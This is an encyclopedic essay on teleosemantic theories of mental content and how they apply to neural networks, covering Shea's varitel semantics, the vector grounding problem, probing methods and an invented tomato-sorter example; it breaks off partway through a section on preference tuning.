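# Teleosemantics and neural networks: whether training history fixes what a model's internal states mean

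## How a function could give an internal state its meaning

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how a state inside an organism or a machine can be about something outside it. On these theories, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that function usually comes from a history of selection or learning. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published an early version in 1984, and Fred Dretske followed in 1986. All three wrote chiefly about animals and people. Philosophers have since applied the approach to artificial neural networks, where training supplies the history. They disagree about whether training makes a language model's states about the world, about text or about what people believe, and whether it fixes how a concept applies to cases that never came up in training.

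Any representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as a pattern of firing in a brain or a pattern of numbers in a computer. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it determines what must be true for the representation to be correct. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The vehicle is a state of the viewer's brain, and its content is *cat*. The state misrepresents because the viewer has applied it to a piece of paper. A theory of content has to explain why the state means *cat*, because a state with no content could not be wrong.

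### Networks, training and the word "representation"

A neural network consists of layers of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. For a given input, a layer's results form a list of numbers called its activation vector. A language model is a network whose inputs are tokens, which are words or parts of words. It first assigns each token a vector. In the transformer, the dominant design, each further layer revises that vector based on the surrounding tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which the vector for "it" can take up information from "class".

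Nobody specifies what these vectors should stand for. In pre-training, the network receives text from a corpus that often runs to trillions of words and computes a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable in that context. Very many such steps produce a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on sample prompts with suitable responses, and after that on people's judgements of which answers are better. This last step is preference tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one method for it. Preference tuning alters weights that pre-training has already set, so a state in the finished model has a history of both predicting text and producing answers that people prefer.

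Machine-learning researchers say activation vectors "represent" things because the word is useful to them. An image classifier that starts from raw pixels may develop early layers that respond to edges and later layers that respond to parts of objects. Landau and Keren (2026) observe in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that describing these layers as representing edges and objects is one of the main ways of making sense of what such a network does. In this loose sense, a representation is any internal encoding that a model can use. Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually require more, but they have not settled what. In *Intro to the Symposium*, the opening paper of a collection on representation in neuroscience and AI, Sprevak and Fallon report "a marked lack of agreement" about what the term means.

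Experiments can take us part of the way from the loose sense to a stricter one. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activations at some layer whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the layer carries that information, but the model might not use it. The researcher therefore also tries an intervention, changing the activations directly to see how the output changes. When Lasri and colleagues erased information about number from a model's activations in 2022, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. Millière and Buckner count this as strong evidence that the model uses what it encodes. They add that the two tests together still do not show that the activation can be correct or incorrect about number. It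 might only be a step in a causal process, and such a step is not right or wrong about anything.

### Why correlation cannot fix content

The simplest theory is that an internal state represents whatever reliably causes it, so a state reliably caused by dogs represents dogs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the crude causal theory and also pointed out its difficulties.

One of them concerns the chain of causes. When someone sees a dog, light reflected from the dog forms a pattern on the retina, which sends signals into the brain. The resulting brain state correlates with every link in that chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* asks why the state should mean *dog* and not *retinal projection of a dog*. In a language model the chain has more links. Horses lead people to form beliefs about horses, those beliefs lead people to write sentences,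 and the tokens of those sentences produce activations. An activation that correlates with the facts about horses will therefore also correlate, perhaps more closely, with what people believe and write about horses.

Error is a deeper problem for the crude causal theory. Suppose a state normally comes on when a dog is in view, and one evening, in poor light, a horse sets it off. We would like to say that the viewer has mistaken a horse for a dog. But the theory includes whatever causes the state in its content, so the state means *dog or horse in poor light*, and the viewer was right. Boghossian states the problem generally in *Naturalizing Content*. To apply a symbol falsely is to apply it to something outside its extension, the set of cases to which it correctly applies, but the theory puts every cause of the symbol inside the extension. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after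 the "or" in the content.

Counting only reliable causes does not solve the problem. A person who systematically takes shrews for mice is reliably wrong, but Cummins points out in *Covariance II* that the crude theory cannot count this as an error, because its defender will treat any reason to think that the state misrepresents a shrew as a better reason to think that we have misdescribed the state's content. The theory also produces the unwanted "or" when nobody has made a mistake. In Boghossian's example, the thought that platypuses are not mammals causes the thought that cows are mammals, so the theory gives the concept of a cow the content *cow or platypus-thought*.

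Another repair would count only causes that operate in good light and at close range. But retinal patterns also cause the dog-state in good light, and *dog in good light* fits the remaining causes as well as *dog* does. Fodor's own answer was that the state's connection with shrews depends on its connection with mice. Shrews set off the mouse-state only because mice do, but mice would still set it off if the viewer learned to tell the two apart. Cummins finds this unconvincing because, if the viewer cannot learn the difference, anything that breaks the connection with shrews will also break the connection with mice.

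The gap between correlation and content also appears in recent work on networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that large models come to resemble one another internally because they all approximate a single underlying reality. Their evidence was that, as models improve, their patterns of similarity between inputs match more closely. Landau and Keren object that this only compares one pattern of correlations with another and leaves open what any of the states represents. They also draw on a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and target properties grows with the size of the model. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this growth, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though more modest ones remained.

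### Functions that come from selection

Teleosemantic theories use the notion of a function to supply the missing standard of correctness. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is historical. Pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so animals with hearts of that kind became common. The noise contributed nothing. A trait's selected-effects function is the past effect that explains why selection kept or copied the trait. In 1991, Karen Neander gave a stricter definition for physiology, on which an organ's function is to do whatever organs of its type did that added to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on their genes) and thereby caused the underlying genotype to be selected.

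Since the function depends on what earlier hearts did, a heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, and is failing at it. A rival approach identifies a part's function with what it currently contributes to a larger system. On this view, a heart that cannot pump has no function of pumping and so cannot be failing at it. The selected-effects notion therefore provides a standard of success and failure based on historical facts. Saying that a heart is supposed to pump means that selection favoured pumping, and no moral or practical "ought" follows.

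The selection that gives a state its function need not involve genes. Dretske appealed to conditioning, through which an inner state comes to control a movement during an animal's lifetime, and Papineau appealed to learning. Justin Garson has argued that it is enough for some items to persist while others drop out, even if nothing is copied. By that looser standard, competition among neural connections would count as selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no established agreement on what counts. This matters a good deal for neural networks, because training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights and does not breed a population of them.

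In the basic teleosemantic account, a state represents C if it has the function of tracking C. For example, certain cells in a frog's visual system fire when a fly goes past and trigger a snap of the tongue. The firing is the vehicle. In ancestral frogs, such firing coincided with flies often enough for the snapping to feed the frogs, which explains why frogs still have the cells. The firing therefore has the function of tracking flies, and so it represents a fly, although there is a long dispute over whether the content is better put as *fly*, *food* or *small, dark, moving thing*.

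The cells also fire when a bee goes past. On the crude causal theory, their content would be *fly or bee*, and the frog would have made no mistake. On the teleosemantic account, bees do not help explain why the cells are there, so the content is still *fly* and the firing is a misrepresentation. Likewise, the viewer who takes a horse for a dog in poor light misrepresents it, provided that learning kept the viewer's state because it tracked dogs. The state does not have to be right most of the time. A frog in a pond full of bees could be wrong about nearly everything it snaps at, as long as past successes were frequent and valuable enough to explain why the state survived.

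### Use or response

Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of the history fixes a state's content. Millikan looks at how the state has been used. On her view, every representation has consumers, which are systems whose own functions depend on the representation matching the world. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger. The splash therefore represents danger, the condition that must hold for diving to do what selection favoured it for, even if many splashes are false alarms. Papineau's theory also works from consequences but starts with desires. A desire's content is the effect for which selection favoured it, and a belief's content is whatever must be true for acting on the belief to satisfy the desire. If someone goes to the fridge because they want food, the accompanying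 belief is that there is food in the fridge, because the trip will succeed only if that is true.

Dretske began with the information that a state carries. In Dretske's strict sense, a state indicates C if, given the local conditions, it never occurs without C. Where only people ring doorbells, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. If squirrels start ringing doorbells too, the ringing no longer indicates a person. In Dretske's developed theory, a state represents C when selection or learning has recruited it to indicate C and to cause some movement. It can then misrepresent by occurring later without C. Fodor questioned whether any state meets the indication condition, since it would have to never misfire throughout the recruitment.

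Neander kept the focus on causes but dropped the demand for perfect reliability. On Neander's account, a visual system has response functions. Selection favoured it for going into a certain state when, say, red is in view, and the state therefore represents red. This also addresses the problem of the causal chain. The system responds to the light that a red surface reflects as well as to the surface itself, but selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the surface, not the reverse, so the state represents the surface.

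The two approaches can assign different meanings to a state with the same history. Paul Pietroski (1992) illustrates this with a story about the kimu, colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. They enjoy the state, and climb a hill each morning to look at the red of the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers escape them, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. By Neander's test, the state represents red, because the mechanism responds to red. Millikan's test implies that it represents a place free of snorf, because the climbing helped only if the hill was free of them. Pietroski thought Millikan's result absurd, since the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result and replies that a state need not represent what triggers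 it. For example, a tortoise can represent something as food although no eye can detect nutritional value. Neander's approach has difficulty with concepts such as *tomorrow*, because a future day cannot cause a present state, but Neander offered it only as a theory of sensory and perceptual states.

A language model in pre-training is in some ways like the kimu. It receives only tokens, so tokens directly trigger its states. On a theory centred on response, those states can mean something further back in the causal chain only if training favoured reacting to the tokens as a means of reacting to that thing. On a theory centred on use, their meaning depends on what had to be the case for the model's outputs to succeed, and during pre-training an output succeeds when it matches the next token.

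### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer program could have meaning of their own, rather than meaning that users read into them, as they do with the words in a book. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry would lead only to more unknown characters. A person who already spoke another language might just manage it, as codebreakers do, by using that language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was like a learner with no first language, who could not even begin.

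Harnad's target was rule-governed symbol manipulation. He proposed neural networks as part of the solution, because they might learn to recognize horses from sensory patterns and so connect the word "horse" to horses. A text-only language model is a neural network without sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore restate the problem for vectors. They grant that a model's vectors are less arbitrary than a classical program's symbols, since words that occur in similar contexts receive vectors that are close together. But closeness is a relation between vectors, and it does not obviously connect any of them to a horse. They are looking for a connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about, which they call referential grounding.

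Bender and Koller (2020) give the best-known version of the challenge in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn that relation. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and in time learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, the octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are and can only send the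 sort of praise that B used to send. Later, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus's answer would reveal that it was not B. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear problem.

The argument has not held up as a prediction about performance. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that later models often give plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. That leaves the claim about meaning, which is that the octopus's signals are not about coconuts, however good its replies are, and that A supplies all the meaning they have. Better replies could not settle whether this claim is true. Bender and Koller also restricted their argument to systems that learn only by predicting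 strings, and allowed that training data containing additional information might teach some aspects of meaning.

Teleosemantics lets us assess the claim without relying on intuitions about an octopus, by asking what a system's states have the function of doing. The function is fairly clear for states that track grammatical number. Predicting verbs requires keeping track of whether subjects are singular or plural, so training puts strong pressure on a network to develop states that do this. That function lies wholly within language. States about things outside language would need a world-involving function, one whose success depends on how those things are, and Millière and Buckner concede that next-token prediction does not seem suited to producing such functions. Anyone who claims that a state in a trained model is about coconuts, and not just the word "coconut", has to show that coconuts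 help explain why training left the model with that state.

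## Shea's varitel semantics and how it applies to a trained network

Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics is a teleosemantic theory with definitions precise enough to apply to a neural network. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) sets out a version in which a system's history determines its function. The meaning of an internal state depends on which of the state's relations to the world explains how the system performs that function. The name "varitel" refers to the variety of relations and functions that the theory allows.

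Shea limits varitel semantics to what he calls subpersonal representations. These can have content without being conscious, justifying a person's beliefs, serving as reasons people give one another, or having the structure of a sentence. Beliefs and desires may need a different theory, so if varitel semantics implies that some state of a language model is about horses, it does not follow that the model believes anything about horses.

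Shea also gives little weight to intuitions about what particular states mean. He judges a theory of content by whether the contents it assigns help to explain behaviour. A rat finds its way back to food because it correctly represents its own position and the food's, and it goes to the wrong place when it misrepresents them. We could always give a purely causal explanation instead, in which inputs change the system's internal states, those states produce movements, and the movements change the surroundings. Talk of content must improve on that explanation. We could say that the movement of a rifle's firing pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger, but this would explain nothing that the causal chain from trigger to pin to bullet doesn't already explain.

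### Which outcomes are a system's job

Shea begins with robustness, defining an output F as a robust outcome function of a system S if S produces F in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different relevant external conditions. Getting nuts from a bird feeder qualifies for a squirrel, which can do it from many starting points and despite wind and slippery poles. The inputs have to differ in a way that is relevant to the system. A mechanism that responds at both 20°C and 19.5°C has only one kind of input, whereas one that responds to warmth and to rising light has two. A constantly shaking ball will roll to the bottom of a rough crater from almost anywhere, but this is not a robust outcome function because the ball is not sensitive to any input.

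The output F must also be a stabilised function of the system S, which means that producing F has systematically helped to sustain its production in one of three ways: by contributing directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it, by contributing through learning to S's disposition to produce it, or, where S is an organism, by contributing directly to S's survival. The restriction to organisms excludes cases such as a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it. The word "directly" excludes some outputs that also help to explain why a behaviour persists. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it reaches again, but only getting the grape does so directly.

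A task function is a robust outcome function that is either stabilised or deliberately designed. Shea includes design because people can build a machine for a task that no feedback would reinforce, such as a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. He grants that functions from design depend on what the designers had in mind, so they cannot explain where meaning originally comes from.

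Because a neural network is not an organism, its task functions most likely come from learning or design. These can produce different task functions. Shea describes a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres electrically. Pressing the lever does nothing for its survival or its offspring, yet learning has made obtaining the stimulation a task function. By the same reasoning, training could give a network a task function that its developers never intended.

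The history can be as recent as learning within an individual's lifetime. But Shea rejects proposals that define a function as whatever would be stabilised in future. Almost any output might turn out to be useful in some circumstances, and a benefit that has not yet happened cannot explain why the system produces the output now.

### Relations that a system can use

An exploitable relation is a relation between a system's internal components and the world, one that the system can use to perform its task. Shea discusses two kinds.

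One exploitable relation is correlational information. A component R in state r carries information about a condition C if P(C | R = r), the probability of C given that state, differs from P(C), the probability of C overall. Harding (2023) reports in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that, to be exploitable, the correlation must also hold across a range of values, and for a single reason rather than by coincidence, so that it can be expected to continue in new cases.

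The other kind is structural correspondence, in which a relation among vehicles matches a relation among the things they stand for. Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, where certain cells fire when the rat is at particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the pattern of co-activation mirrors the layout of the places. For co-activation to represent nearness, the rat must also use this match. Replying to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea discusses a case from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in which a rat might just keep a list of the pairs of places it has moved between. Each entry would carry information, but co-activation would play no part in choosing a route. If the rat instead compares routes by running through chains of co-activated cells, and treats the time each step takes as a guide to distance, then it uses the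 correspondence, and co-activation represents nearness.

Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs* (2026), applies the same requirement to network design. In a transformer, components called attention heads compute dot products between vectors, multiplying their entries pairwise and adding the results, so later processing can depend on how two vectors are related. An older recurrent network compresses what it has read into a single running state and has no operation that compares the vectors of separate words. Mallory concludes that relations between vectors can play a representational role in transformers but not in these recurrent networks. Whether language models have learned structures that match the world is a separate question.

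Any state has many exploitable relations. To choose among them, Shea says that the correlations that constitute content are "those which unmediatedly explain a system's performance of its task functions" (quoted in Salay, 2021, *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*). A relation plays a mediated role if it helps only because of the state's relation to something else. For example, if a person's task function is to keep away from dogs, a state's correlation with dogs explains the success by itself, while its correlation with patterns on the retina helps only because such patterns usually come from dogs.

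The explanation must also follow the steps the system actually takes. Someone can multiply two numbers by long multiplication or by looking up the answer in a table. Both methods give the same result, but only long multiplication uses a state that stands for a carried digit. Shea calls the series of steps a system follows its "algorithm", and a state gets its content from its place in that series.

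The theory combines four sources of task functions with two kinds of relation to give eight conditions, each sufficient for content. Shea does not claim that the list is complete.

### Why there is no consumer

Shea drops Millikan's requirement that a representation have a consumer, a device whose needs help fix the representation's content. He keeps the idea of use but treats the whole system as the user. One reason he gives, in a passage that Salay quotes, is that it is very hard to pick out consumers inside a brain in a principled way.

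A deep network presents the same difficulty, because the activations at one layer affect all the later layers, and no single later layer is clearly the device whose needs determine what the activations mean. Shea doesn't have to identify such a device. On his account, the task function belongs to the whole system, and content depends on what explains the system's performance.

Even in theories that require a consumer, the consumer doesn't have to understand the representations. A honeybee that watches a dance and flies to the nectar only needs to be disposed to fly in the right direction. Shea also describes Moniac, a machine that calculates how money moves through the British economy by letting water run between tanks. The water levels stand for quantities such as income and tax, though the water moves only because of gravity and plumbing.

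### From theory to procedure

To apply the theory to a network, we name the task function, find the vehicles, list their relations to the world, and ask which of these relations explains success. According to Harding, experiments would have to show that part of a language model meets three criteria before we could say that it represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property (Information), the system must use that information to perform its task (Use), and it must be possible for an activation to represent the property incorrectly (Misrepresentation).

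Neither probes nor interventions can reveal a network's task function. A probe reads the network's present activations, and those do not record which outcomes training reinforced. To avoid the dispute over grounding, Harding stipulates a task, consisting of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The resulting verdicts about representation are relative to that choice. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this for particular applications but argues that a general account of representation should not be relative to a task. Shea's theory needs a task that the system really has, which is hard to establish for a language model. Harding points out that pre-training and later tuning have different objectives. It is also unclear whether adapting to examples in a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, counts as a stabilising process.

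Harding takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations that a component produces across the inputs to a task. A single activation vector is like a single message, which is informative only relative to a code. Probes can help locate good candidates for vehicles. If a simple probe can read off whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural at the middle layers but not at the early ones, the middle layers are the place to look. A powerful probe is less helpful because it may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers check for this by shuffling the labels, which leaves only arbitrary pairings to learn. If the probe still succeeds, it can memorise, so its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

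Most of the evidence for relations between activations and properties comes from probes. Let Z be the property and h the activation. The mutual information between them is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know h. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss L, which penalizes giving the true answer a low probability, is at least H(Z | h), so the mutual information is at least H(Z) − L. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. Success on new sentences is also evidence that the correlation is exploitable in Shea's sense. But a probe tests only for the property that someone has labelled, and many different probes may succeed on the same activations.

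Information alone also cannot distinguish being right from being wrong. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) consider a person wearing prism glasses that flip the scene. The person reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system has misrepresented its position. Yet their visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. The error lies in how the rest of the system uses those states, and a probe does not measure that use.

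Finding the relation that explains a network's success requires intervention. To test the Use criterion, Harding would make the activation less informative about the property, for every plausible way in which later layers might read it, while leaving its information about other properties nearly unchanged. The output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If we remove its information about number, both should move towards 50 per cent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, we have changed something other than its information about number.

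Testing Misrepresentation means correcting an activation and checking whether the output improves. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while changing as little else as possible, should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

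Real experiments fall short of this standard. Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number by repeatedly training a linear probe and removing the information it detected. Harding notes that a nonlinear probe can sometimes recover a property after such erasure, and that the method can damage information about other properties. The method gives useful but coarse evidence that a model uses a property. Another common method replaces an activation with one from a different sentence, but this assumes that the model represented that sentence correctly.

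The method is also limited in principle, because when two properties always occur together in the data, it may be impossible to change the information about one without changing the information about the other. Harding accepts that in some such cases there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent. Shea says more about how far his theory can narrow the choice, which matters when one training history fits several contents.

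*Representation in large language models* omits the third criterion, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes, because the paper already sets conditions on accuracy and use. Shea treats the possibility of error as central, since misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure just as correct representation explains success.

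### A tomato sorter

An invented example shows how the theory can be used to choose between two correlations. A grower builds a machine to send ripe tomatoes to a shop and hold back the rest. A camera reads each tomato's colour, and a pad measures how soft it is. Both readings feed a hidden layer with only one unit. The machine sends the tomato if the unit is on and holds it back if the unit is off.

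The weights start at random values. After each decision, someone tastes a slice and reports whether the tomato was ripe, but not what colour it was. We can assume that the taster is always right about ripeness. If the machine sent a ripe tomato or held back an unripe one, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make that decision more likely next time. Otherwise, it adjusts them to make the decision less likely.

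After training, the grower freezes the weights and runs 1,000 tomatoes through the machine. Half are red and half are ripe, and most but not all of the red ones are ripe.

| Tomato | Number | Unit on: sent | Unit off: held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and ripe | 400 | 395 | 5 |
| Red but unripe | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Ripe but not red | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Neither | 400 | 5 | 395 |

The unit is on for 475 of the 500 red tomatoes and off for 475 of the others, so it matches redness in 950 cases and ripeness in only 830. The correlation coefficients are 0.90 for redness and 0.66 for ripeness. If a state meant whatever it correlates with most strongly, the unit would mean *red*.

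On Shea's theory, the vehicle is the unit's activation, and it means *ripe*. The machine's task function is to send ripe tomatoes and hold back unripe ones. It does this in response to both colour and softness, and we can suppose that it does so under different lighting and at different places on the belt. The tasting stabilised this outcome. The machine is even more reliable at sending red tomatoes, but that is a side effect, because a red tomato earned a reward only if it was also ripe. The unit's correlation with redness helps the machine only because four in five red tomatoes are ripe, so the role of that correlation is mediated. The unit's correlation with ripeness helps directly, because the machine succeeds whenever the unit is on and the tomato is ripe.

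The two contents also differ in how well they explain the machine's 170 mistakes. If the unit means *ripe*, it misrepresents exactly those 170 tomatoes, so every mistake has the same explanation. The match is perfect only because one unit controls the whole decision. If the unit means *red*, it misrepresents just 50 tomatoes, and the machine sorts 40 of those correctly. Misrepresentation would then explain only 10 of the mistakes, and the other 160 would come from accurate representations.

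Suppose the grower forces the unit on for every red tomato and off for every other. Its correlation with redness rises to 1, but the number of correct decisions falls from 830 to 800, because the machine can no longer use softness to catch some of the cases in which colour misleads. If the grower corrects the unit for ripeness instead, all 1,000 decisions are right. This is not a clean test by Harding's standard, since changing what a single unit indicates about colour also changes what it indicates about ripeness. The two corrections have different effects only because 200 of the tomatoes are red but not ripe, or ripe but not red.

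The result depends on the machine's history. A second sorter could have exactly the same weights but a trainer who checked each tomato against a colour chart and never tasted one. Its unit would have the same two correlations, but its task function would be to send red tomatoes, so the unit would mean *red*. Probing could not distinguish the two machines. An intervention would give different verdicts only if the experimenter already knew whether to count ripe tomatoes or red ones as successes.

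Under Shea's theory, a state in the first machine could also represent redness if the grower had added an earlier layer, containing that state, to work out the colour under changing light before the machine combined it with softness. Getting the colour right would then be a step in the machine's method, which is why the state could have that content. A larger network might contain both contents in different places.

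### What Shea says about artificial networks

The tomato sorter has only one hidden unit, so the unit's activation and the layer's activation vector are the same thing. In ordinary networks they are different, and Shea looks for content in the vector. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) writes that a deep network's representations are distributed patterns of activation across each layer, not the activity of single units. He reasons that training teaches a network to map regions of its input space to outputs, and that whole patterns carry out this mapping from layer to layer.

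The paper then distinguishes two styles of computation. A basic image classifier learns to output "train" for some images and "cherry" for others, and the right output for trains is almost no guide to the right output for cherries. Shea calls such steps content-specific. They are quick, but the network stores all its knowledge in one set of weights, so learning something new can erase what it learned before. Some newer systems add a separate memory that records individual situations and the rewards that followed. In a new situation, such a system can look up the most similar recorded ones and average their rewards, using the same rule whatever the situations are about. Shea thinks human concepts take part in both styles. On his view, the simpler style is enough for representation, so a network's states can have content even if it does not reason by general rules.

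Shea has also asked how being an agent bears on what a system represents. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett attribute representations on the basis of a whole pattern of behaviour, which must be fairly coherent for the attribution to make sense. Realists such as Shea look for particular internal states with particular contents, and this method doesn't require those contents to fit together. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), Shea argues that realists should add a requirement of coherence when they say what makes an AI system an agent.

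Summarizing that paper in *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends. If the person kept switching priority between the two goals, each action would undo the last, however well planned. An agent therefore needs some way of trading its goals off against one another fairly consistently, and this need grows as its means of pursuing them become more complex.

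Sprevak and Fallon suggest that realists should perhaps ascribe an agent's representations as a group and not one at a time. In his summary, Shea more modestly makes coherence a condition for being an agent, not for having content. The tomato sorter has a state that means *ripe* although it is hardly an agent. Similarly, a language model's states could have definite contents even if those contents conflicted and the model had no settled aims.

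### Is it too easy to have representations?

Some readers will doubt that a tomato sorter represents anything. John Krakauer, who studies how the brain controls movement, makes this objection to the whole theory in his review of Shea's book. He argues that a system with real representations must at least have a model of its surroundings that it can run without current input, as people do when they plan a route before leaving home. Systems that only pass signals from input to output can also meet Shea's conditions, so Krakauer thinks the conditions are too weak to support a theory of mind.

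Shea replies that Krakauer has confused how we tell whether a system has representations with what makes it have them. We may feel confident that a system has them only when its behaviour is sophisticated, but the same arrangement can exist in simpler systems. We need general relativity to explain the orbit of Mercury but not the flight of a cannonball, yet the structures it describes are also present on earth. On Shea's view, planning a route and correcting a reach both involve calculating over internal states that bear useful relations to the world, though the planner can do much more with them.

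Shea introduced his definitions because content was supposed to explain behaviour better than a plain causal story, but in this reply he allows representations in systems where content explains little. This is consistent with the book, which had already said that not every instance of content need be useful, but he needs another way to exclude cases where talk of representation adds nothing. Requiring inner states with exploitable relations excludes some of these cases. A frog whose brain has been destroyed can still wipe an irritant off many parts of its skin, which looks like a robust outcome. Shea says that if the frog does this through a collection of separate reflexes, it does so without representations. A network that had only memorised an answer for each input would be a similar case, and interventions could help show whether a given network works that way.

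Another doubt, raised by Salay, is that content might only be a useful way of describing a mechanism and not something the mechanism really has, even if descriptions in terms of content are our best explanations. Salay thinks Shea assumes from the start that the mechanism really has content. Shea's book offers evidence that vehicles are real. If a visual system gets the colour of a small patch wrong, it is likely to go wrong later about the motion of the whole surface, but in a system that runs in one direction, a late mistake about motion will not upset the earlier judgement of colour. Salay points out that people who treat content as a useful description already agree that the mechanisms are real, so this evidence does not refute them. The disagreement also makes little difference to which content a state gets. Someone who thinks content is only a way of describing the machine can still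 accept all the facts that pick out *ripe* over *red*, namely what the taster rewarded, how the unit varied with the tomatoes and what it did to the output.

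## The view that preference tuning gives language models functions about the world

The unit in the tomato sorter meant *ripe* because someone tasted the tomatoes and training kept whatever helped the machine pick out ripe ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human judgements can do something similar for a language model. During preference tuning, people favour some answers partly because they are true, and their truth usually depends on the world outside language. Training can therefore give one of the model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. They first circulated the argument in April 2023 and published it in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026.

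They claim that some internal states of some language models are about things outside language, and that the outputs these states help cause are about the same things. They do not claim that the models understand language, have beliefs or are conscious. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing what edges are, and a model's states could represent things in the same way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are concerned with what they call intrinsic meaning, which a state has whether or not anyone interprets it. If ants happen to trace the shape of a word in the sand, the shape has only extrinsic meaning, because it means nothing until someone reads it. They read Bender and Koller as claiming that the outputs of language models also have only extrinsic meaning.

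### Five things that "grounding" can mean

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several relations and often confuse them. Referential grounding connects a representation with what it represents, as a map of Paris is connected with the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept with sensory and motor representations, so that "football" might be tied to the feel of kicking and the sight of a pitch. In relational grounding, words get their meaning from other words, as when someone learns what a bachelor is by accepting that bachelors are unmarried men. Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to reach a shared understanding, for instance by asking each other to rephrase. Epistemic grounding connects expressions with a store of information. For example, MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, searched a set of rules about blood infections to find a diagnosis that fitted a patient's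 symptoms.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers the vector grounding problem. Harnad's own solution is sensorimotor grounding, which ties symbols to sensory patterns, and they reply that this only ties one representation to another. If a stored image of a horse is about horses because it resembles them, the resemblance is what grounds it, and a theory still has to explain how. A defender of Harnad could answer that sensory states are connected to the world in a way that text is not, since an actual horse causes them. But this is a claim about referential grounding, and it leaves open whether the connection has to involve a sense organ.

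The remaining candidates have the same weakness. Relations among words connect them only to other words, although Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for logical vocabulary, since the meaning of "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it permits. Two speakers can agree on how to use a word only if their thoughts already have content, and the entries in a knowledge base must also get their meaning from somewhere. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts the choice of referential grounding but maintains that the vector grounding problem is still unsolved.

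### Two conditions for being about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument on two conditions that teleosemantic theories share, rather than on any one theory of content. A state is referentially grounded in something if it stands in a suitable causal-informational relation to that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

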